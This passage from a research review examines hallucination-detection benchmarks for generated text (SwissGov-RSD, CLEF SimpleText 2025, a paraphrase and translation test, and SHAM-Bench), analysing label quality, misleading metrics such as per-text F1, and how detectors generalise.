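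The results for language models are less conclusive than they look. Wastl and colleagues had limited computing resources and did not run the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on the Swiss pages, although o3-mini had performed best of the prompted models on the synthetic documents in these three language pairs. The models they ran date from 2024. The prompt included three pairs of short English headlines as examples, but none of the guidance on whole pages that the annotators received. Wastl and colleagues doubt that better prompts would help much, but they did not test this.

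### Why the scores fell

Fine-tuned models may have learned the patterns of the synthetic documents instead of the task. Their training documents all consisted of short, unrelated sentences joined together. The Swiss pages are continuous official prose, and only 10 to 17 per cent of their tokens are marked, compared with 25 to 30 per cent in the synthetic test.

Correlations declined slightly towards the end of long documents, and Llama often failed to finish its output for texts of more than 1,200 tokens. The language models had to write a label for every token, and sometimes wrote too many or too few. This happened in 7.4 per cent of the Swiss texts for fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and 2.1 per cent for GPT-4o, but in less than 0.1 per cent of the synthetic documents. These failures are too rare to explain correlations near zero. More likely, the correlations were low because the models marked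 too few differences, especially near the end of a document and in the second text.

Inconsistent gold labels probably explain some of the low scores. On the English–French documents, the XLM-R method had a correlation of 0.02 with one annotator's labels and 0.17 with the other's, though the two annotators labeled mostly different documents. Both correlations are low, so the method would still score poorly with a different choice of annotator.

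Language models can do better on short texts. In *Explainable Semantic Textual Similarity via Dissimilar Span Detection*, Lozano, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) used 1,000 English sentence pairs averaging about 11 words per sentence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the differing spans with an F1 of 0.75, a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 0.69, and the best embedding-based method scored 0.55. This order is the reverse of that on the Swiss pages, which suggests that language models can compare meanings but have trouble doing so for every word of two long documents in different languages. The sentence task is also easier because every marked span has a counterpart in the other sentence. Lozano and colleagues note that hallucination detection would also have to cover spans that appear on only one side.

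Long documents are a problem for the best-match score because a token with no true counterpart is more likely to closely match an unrelated token, such as the same name in an unrelated paragraph, and a single close match is enough to lower its score. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2026) therefore introduces CTFAlign, a method that limits which parts of the other document a token can be matched to. CTFAlign first compares large blocks of the two documents, keeps the blocks that match and their neighbours, and repeats the process with smaller blocks until it reaches single tokens.

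| Best-match score with Qwen3-Embedding 4B | English–German | English–French | English–Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Follow-up, unrestricted search | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Follow-up, CTFAlign | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

These are the best published scores on SwissGov-RSD, but restricting the search accounts for less than half of the gain. The rest probably came from taking embeddings from the model's twentieth layer instead of its last. A simpler restriction, which favours matches at the same relative position in both documents, helped little and slightly lowered the Italian score. That makes sense, because one version of a page may have an extra paragraph that shifts everything after it.

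The same study tested a newer language model, GPT-5.4-mini, on listing which words correspond in two texts, with one example in the prompt. Its error rate was between 0.18 and 0.63 on sentences, depending on the languages, but between 0.94 and 1.00 on whole documents, where 1 means that no links were right. Although the task is different, labelling a long document in one pass still seems difficult.

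### Using the comparison to check generated text

SwissGov-RSD contains published government pages rather than model outputs, so it tests whether a detector can compare meanings but not whether it can find the errors that models make. A detector could do well on outdated pages and missing paragraphs and still miss an invented citation or a wrong number in a fluent summary.

Treating one text as the source and the other as the output can turn the task into a test of faithfulness. Marks on the output then suggest unsupported content, and marks on the source suggest omissions. But some differences on the Swiss scale would not be hallucinations. For example, any reader of a Swiss government page could infer the added "Swiss" in "Swiss Federal Chancellery". The label measures only the size of a difference, so an evaluator would need another way to separate such additions from unsupported ones.

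Highlighting differences in both texts can help people check translations. In *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting*, Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat (2023) highlighted pairs of phrases whose removal made a sentence and its translation more similar. Their highlights matched human ones with an F1 of 0.62 in English and 0.64 in French, while two standard methods that highlight words separately scored about 0.40, no better than random highlighting. In user studies, the paired highlights helped annotators find small differences in human translations and critical errors in machine translations from Portuguese.

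Wastl and colleagues also tested the best-match score on machine translations from WMT's 2024 competition, using only the additions and omissions that professional annotators had marked. They measured how often a marked token scored higher than an unmarked one, where guessing gives 0.5. With CTFAlign, the result on whole documents was 0.86 for additions and 0.87 for omissions in English–German, and 0.77 and 0.79 in Japanese–Chinese. The method can therefore find some real model errors, but this test left out mistranslations, such as a wrong weekday, which has a close match in the source.

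## SimpleText: simplified sentences judged with and without the source

Text simplification avoids one difficulty of the Swiss pages, because the original, the simplified version and any human-written reference are all in the same language. SimpleText, a yearly competition on making scientific writing easier to read, is part of CLEF, a European conference that runs shared evaluations. In 2025 it used simplified texts to test hallucination detectors with and without the source. Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues (2025), who organised the hallucination task, concluded in *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 2* that detectors can find added content accurately even without the source. The scores are weak evidence for this, because nine in ten test sentences had the same label.

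### What simplification systems add

The organisers had kept teams' outputs from earlier years. Of the 36 submissions in 2024, 17 had whole unsupported sentences in their outputs for at least a tenth of the inputs, and seven had them for at least half.

One abstract proposes a way to enlarge images with a neural network. A system's simplified version adds that the results were "found to be inconclusive" and that the methods are "designed to help people with mental health problems". A reader who saw only the simplified version would probably suspect the second addition but not the first.

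Such additions often come at the end. A model given one sentence from an abstract may simplify it and then add text that could plausibly come next. The continuation is usually coherent, which makes it hard to spot.

### Labels based on word overlap

In the first subtask, detectors had to decide whether a generated sentence was "spurious". The labels came from a program that aligned each sentence's tokens with the source abstract and marked the sentence spurious if more than 10 per cent of its tokens had no match.

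This rule measures copying more than support. In an example that the organisers present as spurious, a system changed "We propose the in vivo/vitro use of prokaryotic adaptive immune systems" to "We suggest that in vivo/vitro use". The whole sentence has about 17 tokens, so the two new words exceed the threshold, although the meaning is almost the same. A single new word does not exceed it in a sentence of ten or more tokens, so a wrong weekday or an inserted "not" would usually go undetected.

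A good simplification replaces difficult words, so the rule will often label it spurious. This helps explain why 90.1 per cent of the 3,336 test sentences without a source were labelled spurious, and 89.8 per cent of the 3,379 with one.

### Scores in the two conditions

Because so many sentences are spurious, flagging every sentence gives an F1 of 0.95. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is more informative, because it is 0.50 for any detector that cannot distinguish spurious sentences from the others. Teams submitted only yes-or-no labels, so AUROC is the average of the share of spurious sentences that the detector flagged and the share of other sentences that it did not flag.

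| Detector | F1 without source | F1 with source | AUROC without source | AUROC with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every sentence | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DS@GT, BERT classifier | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| DUTH, classifier on word features | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| DS@GT, Llama as judge | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| UBOnlp, GPT-4o | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| SINAI, text matching | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
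| AIIRLab, cross-encoder | – | 0.99 | – | 0.95 |

Without the source, the best F1 is therefore no better than flagging every sentence would achieve, and the best accuracy, 91 per cent, is one point higher than that baseline. The organisers acknowledge that the imbalance may explain part of the result. Access to the source does improve detection. AIIRLab's cross-encoder, a model that reads two texts together, used the source and caught 99 per cent of the spurious sentences while wrongly flagging about 9 per cent of the others. The BERT classifier, which did not use the source, caught 97 per cent but wrongly flagged about 69 per cent of the others. Despite this, their F1 scores differ by only 0.04.

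Several rows do not really compare the two conditions. Marturi and Elwazzan (2025) explain in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches* that the DS@GT team's BERT classifier never read a source, so its two scores should be nearly the same. In the condition without sources, the team searched the collection of source abstracts for the five passages most similar to each sentence and gave them to its Llama judge, so the judge's AUROC of 0.70 is not evidence that detection works without a source.

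The GPT-4o experiment in *UBOnlp Report at the SimpleText lab of CLEF 2025* (Vendeville, Ermakova and colleagues, 2025) is cleaner because it used almost the same prompt in both conditions and added the source to one of them. Without the source, GPT-4o could barely distinguish spurious sentences from the others, flagging 21 per cent of the former and about 17 per cent of the latter. With the source, it flagged 71 per cent of the spurious sentences and about 33 per cent of the others. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the labels. The prompt asked about hallucinations, but the labels can count a faithful paraphrase as spurious if it uses too many new words, so a model that accepts the paraphrase loses credit.

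### Why some sentences give themselves away

Collado-Montañez, Ortiz-Zambrano and colleagues (2025), in *SINAI in SimpleText CLEF 2025*, looked for patterns in the training data before building a detector. Of the 1,399 non-spurious sentences, 244 were a single full stop, presumably left over from automatic sentence splitting. All 1,241 sentences that ended with two spaces were spurious. One breaks off mid-word, after "practical implications in an e-". Spurious sentences averaged more than 15 words, compared with about 11 for the others.

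Other sentences contain a chatbot's remarks to its user, such as "Here's the simplified sentence", which a detector can recognise without the source. The DUTH classifier's AUROC of 0.70 suggests that word features carry some information about the labels, but the classifier also flagged about 39 per cent of the sentences that were not spurious.

One SINAI submission used only the patterns for single-word sentences and double spaces, and labelled every other sentence spurious. It is at the top of the organisers' table for detection without sources, with an F1 of 0.953. Its AUROC was 0.555, which means it correctly accepted about one in nine of the non-spurious sentences.

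The team's best system with access to the source was almost as simple. It accepted a sentence if it was only a full stop or closely matched a passage in the abstract, and flagged nearly everything else. Its AUROC of 0.98 was the highest of any submission. Because the labels are based on word overlap, a program can reproduce them by measuring word overlap, so the near-perfect scores with the source do not show that detectors can recognise a false statement.

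For the condition without sources, the SINAI team used a Llama model to generate a context for each sentence and applied the same matching rules to it. The generated context often repeated the sentence word for word, so the detector accepted many spurious sentences and its F1 fell to 0.47. A context generated from the output cannot replace the source, because it will tend to support the output whether or not the source does.

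None of this shows whether a detector without the source can find subtle changes of meaning. Many such changes would not count as spurious under the 10 per cent rule. A collection labelled by people is more useful for this question, although all the detectors tested on it had the source.

### Fourteen kinds of simplification error

Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025), in *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, divide errors into fourteen types in four groups:

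- Fluency errors are random strings, broken syntax, self-contradiction, minor punctuation or grammar mistakes, and needless repetition.
- Alignment errors are missing or misplaced formatting symbols, and extra material such as a new question or a leftover prompt.
- Information errors are statements that contradict the source, statements that contradict general knowledge, and changes of topic.
- Simplification errors are overgeneralisation, overspecification, loss of important content, and additions outside the scope of the task.

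They use "faithfulness hallucination" only for a statement that contradicts the source. Several of their other error types can also be hallucinations in this report's broader sense. One is overspecification, as when a study of climate change and wildlife becomes a study of climate change and polar bears. The new sentence is fluent and plausible, so only the source reveals the error.

Simplification also makes some additions desirable, such as a definition of a technical term. Let S be the facts in the source, G the facts in the output, and I the facts that the intended reader needs. Then:

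clarification = (G ∩ I) \ S

out-of-scope addition = G \ (S ∪ I)

loss of important content = (S ∩ I) \ G

The first set contains new facts that help the reader, which are not errors. The second contains new facts that the reader does not need, and the third contains needed facts that the output leaves out. The source alone shows whether a fact is new or missing, but someone still has to decide what the reader needs, which depends on whether the text is for a child, a language learner or a non-specialist adult.

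Ten annotators, including master's students in translation and technical writing, labelled 2,659 simplified sentences from the 2024 competition. They found at least one error in 69 per cent of the sentences. The most common error was loss of important content, in 19.6 per cent, followed by out-of-scope additions (15.7 per cent) and contradictions of the source (13.5 per cent). Only 23 sentences contradicted general knowledge without directly contradicting the source.

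Five of the annotators also labelled a separate set of 104 items to measure their agreement. The table gives Fleiss's kappa on that set and the best F1 any team achieved on the full collection in the competition's second subtask, error classification.

| Group | Sentences affected (%) | Fleiss's kappa | Unanimous items (%) | Best F1 in the competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 30.8 | 0.34 | 38.9 | 0.76 |
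| Fluency | 22.0 | 0.38 | 67.3 | 0.32 |
| Alignment | 5.2 | 0.45 | 76.8 | 0.47 |
| Information | 19.1 | 0.02 | 47.3 | 0.30 |
| Simplification | 43.9 | 0.26 | 25.2 | 0.37 |

Agreement was low throughout, and lowest for information errors, which are the closest to hallucination. The kappa of 0.02 may be a misprint, because the kappas for individual pairs of annotators average 0.20, but even 0.20 would be poor. On items that appeared twice, two of the five annotators were fully consistent with themselves, while one had a consistency rate of only 0.56.

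The definitions probably contributed. The guidelines illustrate both overgeneralisation and loss of important content with the same example, in which a measles vaccine for children becomes a vaccine that "prevents diseases". The output is vaguer than the source and leaves something out, so an annotator could reasonably choose either label or both.

### Existing detectors on the hand-labelled errors

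Vendeville and colleagues tested six existing methods on the collection. FactCC, a BERT model trained on artificial errors in summaries, best separated sentences with any error from those without, with an AUROC of 0.68. FEQA and QAGS, which generate questions and compare the answers drawn from two texts, scored 0.52 and 0.51.

BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are, had an AUROC of only 0.23. A value so far below 0.5 means that the method separates correct from flawed sentences well but ranks them in the wrong order, though the researchers interpret it as limited ability. Similarity should be higher for correct sentences than for flawed ones, so the score has to be reversed before it can detect errors. Reversing it would give an AUROC of 0.77, better than FactCC's. Even that result might mostly reflect how much a system rewrote the sentence, since a system that copies its input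 rarely makes a mistake.

For individual error types, the researchers report the area under the precision-recall curve. A random detector's area roughly equals the share of sentences with that error, so the last column divides FactCC's area by that share.

| Error type | Sentences affected (%) | FactCC's area | Times the random level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover prompt or extra question | 3.6 | 0.120 | 3.3 |
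| Change of topic | 5.7 | 0.150 | 2.6 |
| Random strings | 5.3 | 0.111 | 2.1 |
| Out-of-scope addition | 15.7 | 0.249 | 1.6 |
| Contradiction of the source | 13.5 | 0.170 | 1.3 |
| Loss of important content | 19.6 | 0.207 | 1.1 |
| Overgeneralisation | 11.5 | 0.121 | 1.1 |

FactCC did best on stray and off-topic text, which a reader could often recognise without the source. It was barely better than chance at finding lost content and overgeneralisation, and not much better at finding contradictions. FactCC is an old detector, and newer models may do better. Still, its results suggest that a detector that catches obvious additions may miss subtle changes of meaning.

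The competition's results on the same sentences support the same conclusion, though they are harder to interpret. Teams trained their systems on 42,392 sentences with artificial errors and were tested on real ones. Calling every sentence error-free would give an F1 of 0.47 for the "no error" label, and the best system reached 0.76. Scores for the error groups were much lower.

Vendeville and colleagues write that they counted a group of errors as present in a sentence if the sentence had any error from that group. Under that rule, flagging every sentence would score 0.61 for simplification errors, far above the winner's 0.37. The published scores are more likely averages over the individual error types, because a submission that apparently flagged nothing has precision-recall areas close to the average frequency of those types. Flagging everything would then score about 0.23, clearly below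 the winner's score.

### Simplifying without adding anything

In the third subtask, two teams submitted pairs of simplifications, with one in each pair made with special care to stay close to the source. The organisers aligned each output with its source and looked for extra sentences at the end of the output.

AIIRLab's ordinary system added such content to 394 of 9,160 sentences, and its careful version to 17. In *AIIRLab Systems for CLEF 2025 SimpleText*, Largey, Wu and Mansouri (2025) report that many of their fine-tuned models were prone to extraneous output, and they changed their prompts to ask for only the simplified text. This is a simple and effective remedy for stray text, but the count does not measure whether the remaining sentences were accurate.

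DS@GT had a Llama model compare each simplification with the source and correct it. The number of simplifications with extra endings fell from 538 to 504 out of 666 for whole abstracts but rose from 206 to 477 for single sentences, so asking a model to remove unsupported content can evidently lead it to add more.

The usual score for simplification, SARI, does little to discourage these additions. It compares a system's output with the source and human-written references, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the system keeps, deletes and adds words. The DS@GT system that added extra endings to 81 per cent of abstracts scored 42.9, while AIIRLab's system, which added almost none, scored 40.9. SARI uses the aligned source but does not check whether each added sentence has any support.

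CLEF's *SimpleText* page lists the hallucination task again for 2026. *CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track Simplify Scientific Text (and Nothing More)* (2026) describes the plan as a continuation of the 2025 setup, with a new task on classifying papers by research area.

### Choosing the unfaithful paraphrase or translation

*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) studies subtler errors. The detectors received a source sentence and two paraphrases or translations, and had to choose the one with a hallucination. An output counts as hallucinated if it does not follow from the source. In one example, the source describes the weather as cold and wet. An output that calls it cold and windy is a hallucination, while one that mentions only the cold is merely incomplete. The paper calls all hallucinations of this kind intrinsic,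 although some are additions that other researchers would call extrinsic.

The paraphrases are in English and Swedish, with 119 test items in each language. The translations are between English and French and between English and German, with 100 items in each direction. Ten error categories cover additions, names, numbers, unit or currency conversions, dates, gender, pronouns, antonyms, tense and negation. An eleventh covers hallucinations that language models produced themselves and that fit none of the other categories.

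Two language models paraphrased each source sentence. If a paraphrase was faithful, an annotator made a second version with an error. Three annotators agreed closely on which paraphrases were hallucinated, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90 in English and 0.88 in Swedish. Most of the translations came from an existing set of deliberately flawed examples.

The researchers compared language models with a much smaller entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives F1 scores, which for the language models are averages over six English prompts. Guessing would score about 0.5.

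| Model | English paraphrase | Swedish paraphrase | English to French | French to English | English to German | German to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

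The entailment model did best on paraphrases, while Mixtral 8x7B led or tied in three of the four translation directions. Llama 3 70B averaged 0.86 on English paraphrases and reached 0.94 with its best prompt. With test sets this small, a difference of 0.05 is only five or six items.

Some low scores reflect trouble with the instructions. Mixtral 8x22B often answered that both outputs were hallucinated, or that neither was, which counted as an error. Llama 3 8B scored between 0.35 and 0.60 on English paraphrases with five of the prompts, but 0.87 when asked which output "supports" the source. Error rates varied across the eleven categories without a clear pattern.

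These scores show that models can often detect a changed number or a missing "not" when they have the source. But the task is easier than ordinary detection, because a model can compare the two outputs and rely on exactly one being wrong. Gogoulou and colleagues did not run a version without the source, so their results don't show how much of the accuracy depended on it.

The entailment results also cast doubt on SimpleText's labels. Marturi and Elwazzan tested a different entailment model on SimpleText, with the source abstracts available, and it found contradictions in only 12 per cent of the "spurious" sentences, about the same rate as in the other sentences. The model may have performed poorly on scientific abstracts, which the team had to divide into overlapping passages. But the result would also be expected if many sentences were labelled spurious only because they used different words.

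## SHAM-Bench: one test for detectors across six tasks

SimpleText's detectors could score well by measuring word overlap, because a program had used word overlap to produce the labels. Any benchmark built from a single dataset has a similar risk, since a detector can learn the quirks of that dataset's labels. Huang and Lane released SHAM-Bench in October 2026 to find out which detectors work on unfamiliar data. It combines six human-annotated datasets in one format and scores every detector in the same way.

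### Nine test sets from six datasets

SHAM-Bench has 6,461 generated texts, which Huang and Lane divide into six tasks.

| Task | Dataset | Texts | Hallucinated words (%) | What the detector receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from supplied passages | RAGTruth | 875 | 4.1 | Source |
| Business descriptions | RAGTruth | 900 | 4.0 | Source |
| Summaries | RAGTruth | 900 | 3.0 | Source |
| Summaries | FaithBench | 745 | 15.4 | Source |
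| Summaries | Zhou and colleagues | 1,995 | 46.6 | Source |
| Translations | Zhou and colleagues | 479 | 13.6 | Source and reference |
| Answers from memory | FAVABench | 261 | 14.2 | Retrieved evidence |
| Answers from memory | Mu-SHROOM | 154 | 32.6 | Retrieved evidence |
| Biographies | HalluEntity | 152 | 22.7 | Retrieved evidence |

The texts in the last three rows have no source, because chatbots wrote them from memory. Huang and Lane had GPT-5 retrieve evidence for each text afterwards. The original annotators used different evidence, so a detector can lose credit for correctly following what GPT-5 found.

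These three sets hold only 9 per cent of the texts but determine a third of the overall score, because that score is the unweighted average of the six task scores. The 152 biographies so count as much as the 3,640 summaries.

### RAGTruth

The largest contributor is RAGTruth, a dataset for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up text and gives it to a language model as the source for its answer. To build it, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave the same 2,965 inputs to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2, and collected 17,790 responses.

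The inputs cover three tasks. The models had to answer 989 everyday questions, each from three web passages. They also described 1,033 restaurants and nightlife venues, each from a structured record and a few customer reviews, and summarised 943 news articles.

Annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related subject saw the source next to all six responses. Two people marked each response independently, and a third reviewed it if their marks differed considerably. The two agreed on 91.8 per cent of responses and 78.8 per cent of spans, without correction for chance. The annotators found 14,289 hallucinated spans in 43 per cent of the responses. Hallucinations appeared in 69 per cent of business descriptions and about 30 per cent of responses for the other two tasks.

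Each span either conflicts with the source or is baseless, and is either evident or subtle. In one subtle baseless case, a reviewer had praised a restaurant's happy hour, and the model added that it runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm.

RAGTruth measures faithfulness, not factuality, but it tags 13.5 per cent of the marked spans as possibly true. Another 11.5 per cent are tagged because a model treated a blank field as a "no". These blank-field spans make up 59 per cent of GPT-4's marked spans in the business descriptions, so GPT-4 would look much more faithful if researchers accepted that reading. Researchers can use the tags to change which spans count as hallucinations.

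### FaithBench, FAVABench and HalluEntity

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on difficult summaries by ten newer models, favouring passages on which five existing detectors often disagreed. Annotators labelled each suspicious span as unwanted, benign (unsupported but true or reasonable) or questionable. They first worked alone, with agreement sometimes as low as zero, then discussed their differences. After discussion, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 for separating unwanted hallucinations from benign ones and clean summaries, and 0.58 with "questionable" as a third category.

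Bao and colleagues report that the best detectors had close to 50 per cent balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hallucinated and on clean summaries. This is less surprising given that the summaries were selected because detectors disagreed about them. When two detectors disagree about a summary, exactly one is right, so detectors tested on their own disagreements will average about 50 per cent. The five used for selection averaged 51.5 per cent, and the others reached at most 57.7 per cent. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) later reported 84.0 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini with a new prompting method.

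FAVABench consists of chatbot answers to open-ended questions, in which people marked factual errors and their types. The same project produced FAVA, a detector trained on artificial errors to find and correct mistakes with the help of retrieved documents (*Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, 2024).

HalluEntity has 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues built it for *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (2025) from an earlier dataset that had split each biography into short facts labelled true or false. They used GPT-4o to divide the biographies into 18,785 short units and transfer the labels to them, then checked the results by hand. In "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", the date is correct and the place is hallucinated. Errors were more common in the last six words of a sentence (36 per cent)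 than in the first six (9 per cent).

### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Huang and Lane compared five detectors that mark spans. Niu and colleagues' detector is a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, trained on RAGTruth. LettuceDetect is a much smaller model trained on the same data. FAVA and the English PsiloQA model were trained on machine-made labels. GPT-5-mini had no special training, only instructions and four examples.

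The table gives the overall F1 for each detector. The other two columns are plain averages, one over the three RAGTruth sets and one over the six remaining sets.

| Detector | Overall | RAGTruth sets | Other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 trained on RAGTruth | 0.518 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5-mini with reasoning | 0.498 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.482 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| FAVA | 0.381 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
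| PsiloQA | 0.239 | 0.07 | 0.35 |

The Llama 2 detector ranks first because of its score on RAGTruth. Outside RAGTruth, its score falls by more than half and GPT-5-mini is clearly ahead. The score drops even within summarization, from 0.84 on RAGTruth to 0.32 on FaithBench. GPT-5-mini also has the best overall score for finding hallucinated sentences, 0.69 compared with 0.64 for the next best.

Training on a related dataset does not guarantee a good result either. FAVA scored only 0.24 on FAVABench. No detector exceeded 0.33 on that dataset, so the retrieved evidence or the labels may partly explain the low scores.

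*Enoki* (2026) gives some independent support for the advantage of prompting. On HalluEntity, a prompted GPT-5.2 had an AUROC of 0.78, while detectors trained on RAGTruth or PsiloQA scored between 0.67 and 0.72. But the best trained detector had a slightly higher area under the precision-recall curve, 0.39 versus 0.37.

### A high score for marking nothing

Huang and Lane calculate F1 separately for each text and then average the results. If a text has no hallucinations and the detector marks nothing, precision and recall are both zero divided by zero. They do not state a rule for this case, but they report that one model's average F1 on clean texts was 0.13 without reasoning and 0.67 with it. Any false alarm on a clean text gives an F1 of zero, so these averages must come from unmarked clean texts, which presumably score 1.

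As in Mu-SHROOM, a detector that marks nothing would then get a score equal to the share of texts without errors. For RAGTruth, that share can be calculated from the recall figures that *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) reports for whole responses. These figures imply that 160 of the 875 answers, 579 of the 900 business descriptions and 204 of the 900 summaries contain an error.

| Detector | Answers | Business descriptions | Summaries |
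|---|---|---|---|
| Marking nothing | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 trained on RAGTruth | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| FAVA | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5-mini with reasoning | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Olmo 3 with reasoning and a tuned prompt | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.75 |

On answers and summaries, a detector that marks nothing outscores GPT-5-mini by more than 0.2. To see how this happens, suppose 82 of 100 answers are clean, and a detector raises a false alarm on 20 of them and achieves an F1 of 0.60 on each of the 18 flawed answers. Its average is (62 × 1 + 18 × 0.60) / 100 = 0.73, compared with 0.82 for a detector that marks nothing.

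Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scores almost the same as a detector that marks nothing. An automatic method rewrote the model's prompt using only five examples per test set, and the new prompt probably made it leave most RAGTruth texts unmarked. Its score fell from 0.50 to 0.36 on business descriptions but rose from 0.54 to 0.79 on answers, and its overall score rose slightly.

Huang and Lane describe FAVA as competitive on RAGTruth's answers and summaries, and suggest that these texts resemble its training data. But FAVA scores lower on both than a detector that marks nothing, so a simpler explanation is that FAVA marks little.

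Pooling all the characters, as WMT did for error spans, avoids the problem because clean texts affect the score only through false alarms. Niu and colleagues reported a pooled F1 of 0.39 for their detector on summaries, compared with 0.84 in SHAM-Bench. The choice of method can also change the ranking. Kovács and Recski found LettuceDetect ahead of Niu and colleagues' detector on all three tasks (0.64 to 0.58 on answers, for example), but it ranks behind on all three in SHAM-Bench. This comparison is rough because the two evaluations may have used different versions of the detectors.

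Averaging by text rewards detectors that leave correct text alone, which people want. But it combines performance on clean and flawed texts in one number, and separate scores would be easier to interpret.

### Why detectors repeat the rate they learned

Huang and Lane compared how much text the trained detectors marked with how much of their training data was hallucinated. The detector trained on RAGTruth, where most summaries contain few errors or none, marked too little in the summaries from FaithBench and from Zhou and colleagues. PsiloQA's detector, for which 96 per cent of the training texts contain hallucinations, marked too much almost everywhere.

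This is what one would expect from a model that learns to predict labels. Its estimate for a word depends partly on clues in the text and partly on how common hallucinations were in training:

odds that a word is hallucinated = odds in the training data × strength of the clue

Two detectors can both weigh a clue correctly and still disagree about a word, if their training data contained different shares of hallucinated words. Suppose a clue is five times as common among hallucinated words as among correct ones. If 4 per cent of the training words were hallucinated, the odds that a word with this clue is hallucinated are 0.04/0.96 × 5 = 0.21, a probability of 17 per cent, and the detector leaves the word unmarked. If 30 per cent were hallucinated, the odds are 0.30/0.70 × 5 = 2.14, a probability of 68 per cent, and the detector marks the word.

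A detector trained on data with a high hallucination rate can therefore look good wherever hallucinations are common. On the biographies, PsiloQA's detector had a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.24. Since 23 per cent of the words were hallucinated, it must have marked nearly every word in the biographies as a hallucination. Its F1 of 0.36 was still higher than LettuceDetect's and FAVA's.

Huang and Lane recommend training data that include enough rare errors but keep a realistic rate of hallucination. Balancing the two labels, as Liu and colleagues did for HaDes, makes training easier but trains the detector on a rate that most real texts don't have. Developers can partly correct for this by adjusting the detector's threshold if they know roughly how common errors will be.

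### What reasoning adds

Huang and Lane tested three language models with and without written intermediate reasoning before the answer. With reasoning, overall F1 rose from 0.298 to 0.442 for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 0.425 to 0.498 for GPT-5-mini, and from 0.383 to 0.425 for Olmo 3. The Olmo 3 comparison uses two separately trained versions of the model, so reasoning may not explain the whole gain.

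Huang and Lane conclude that reasoning helps every model on every task, which their results don't quite support:

| Task | Qwen3-4B without reasoning | Qwen3-4B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from supplied passages | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Business descriptions | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Summaries | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Answers from memory | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Translations | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Biographies | 0.36 | 0.33 |

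With reasoning, Qwen3-4B improved most on RAGTruth's answers, where most texts are clean, and got slightly worse on translations and biographies. It raised false alarms on most clean texts without reasoning, but on only about a third of them with it. Most of its gain therefore seems to come from ruling out false alarms. Olmo 3 flagged too few errors without reasoning, and reasoning raised its F1 on flawed texts from 0.28 to 0.39. GPT-5-mini improved on all six tasks, most on business descriptions (from 0.32 to 0.53).

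### Disputed labels

Huang and Lane also found that GPT-5-mini's marks overlapped at least partly with 7,542 of the 10,066 gold spans, or 75 per cent. They take this as evidence that many apparent errors are disagreements about boundaries. But the differences were large, with spans averaging 23 words longer than the annotators' where GPT-5-mini marked too much and 31 words shorter where it marked too little. Partial overlap is also a generous standard, because a detector that marked every word would overlap with all 10,066 spans.

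They then asked GPT-5.4 why GPT-5-mini had missed the other 2,524 spans. It attributed 64 per cent of the misses to human labelling errors, 14 per cent to overgeneralisation, 11 per cent to unsupported details, 7 per cent to misattribution and 3 per cent to subjective language. If the 64 per cent figure is right, about 1,600 gold spans, or 16 per cent of the total, are questionable.

That condition is far from certain, because nobody checked GPT-5.4's answers by hand, and Huang and Lane call the proportions approximate. Their broad definition of a labelling error also includes acceptable paraphrases, modest inferences and fragments left by a different choice of boundary, so some of these "errors" may be correct under the annotators' own rules. And GPT-5.4 judged only spans that a related OpenAI model had not flagged. If both models miss the same real error, GPT-5.4 will count the annotator's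 correct label as a mistake.

The verdict gives people a useful list of labels to review, but it can't establish how many of those labels are wrong. It also gives no information about errors the annotators missed, because GPT-5.4 received only text they had marked.

Missed errors may be the bigger problem in RAGTruth. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model's judgements with the original labels on 2,675 test responses. The two differed on 1,546 responses, which two of the researchers then checked against the source. The new labels contain 3.1 times as many hallucinated spans and 1.68 times as many hallucinated responses. The share of clean responses would fall from about 65 to 41 per cent.

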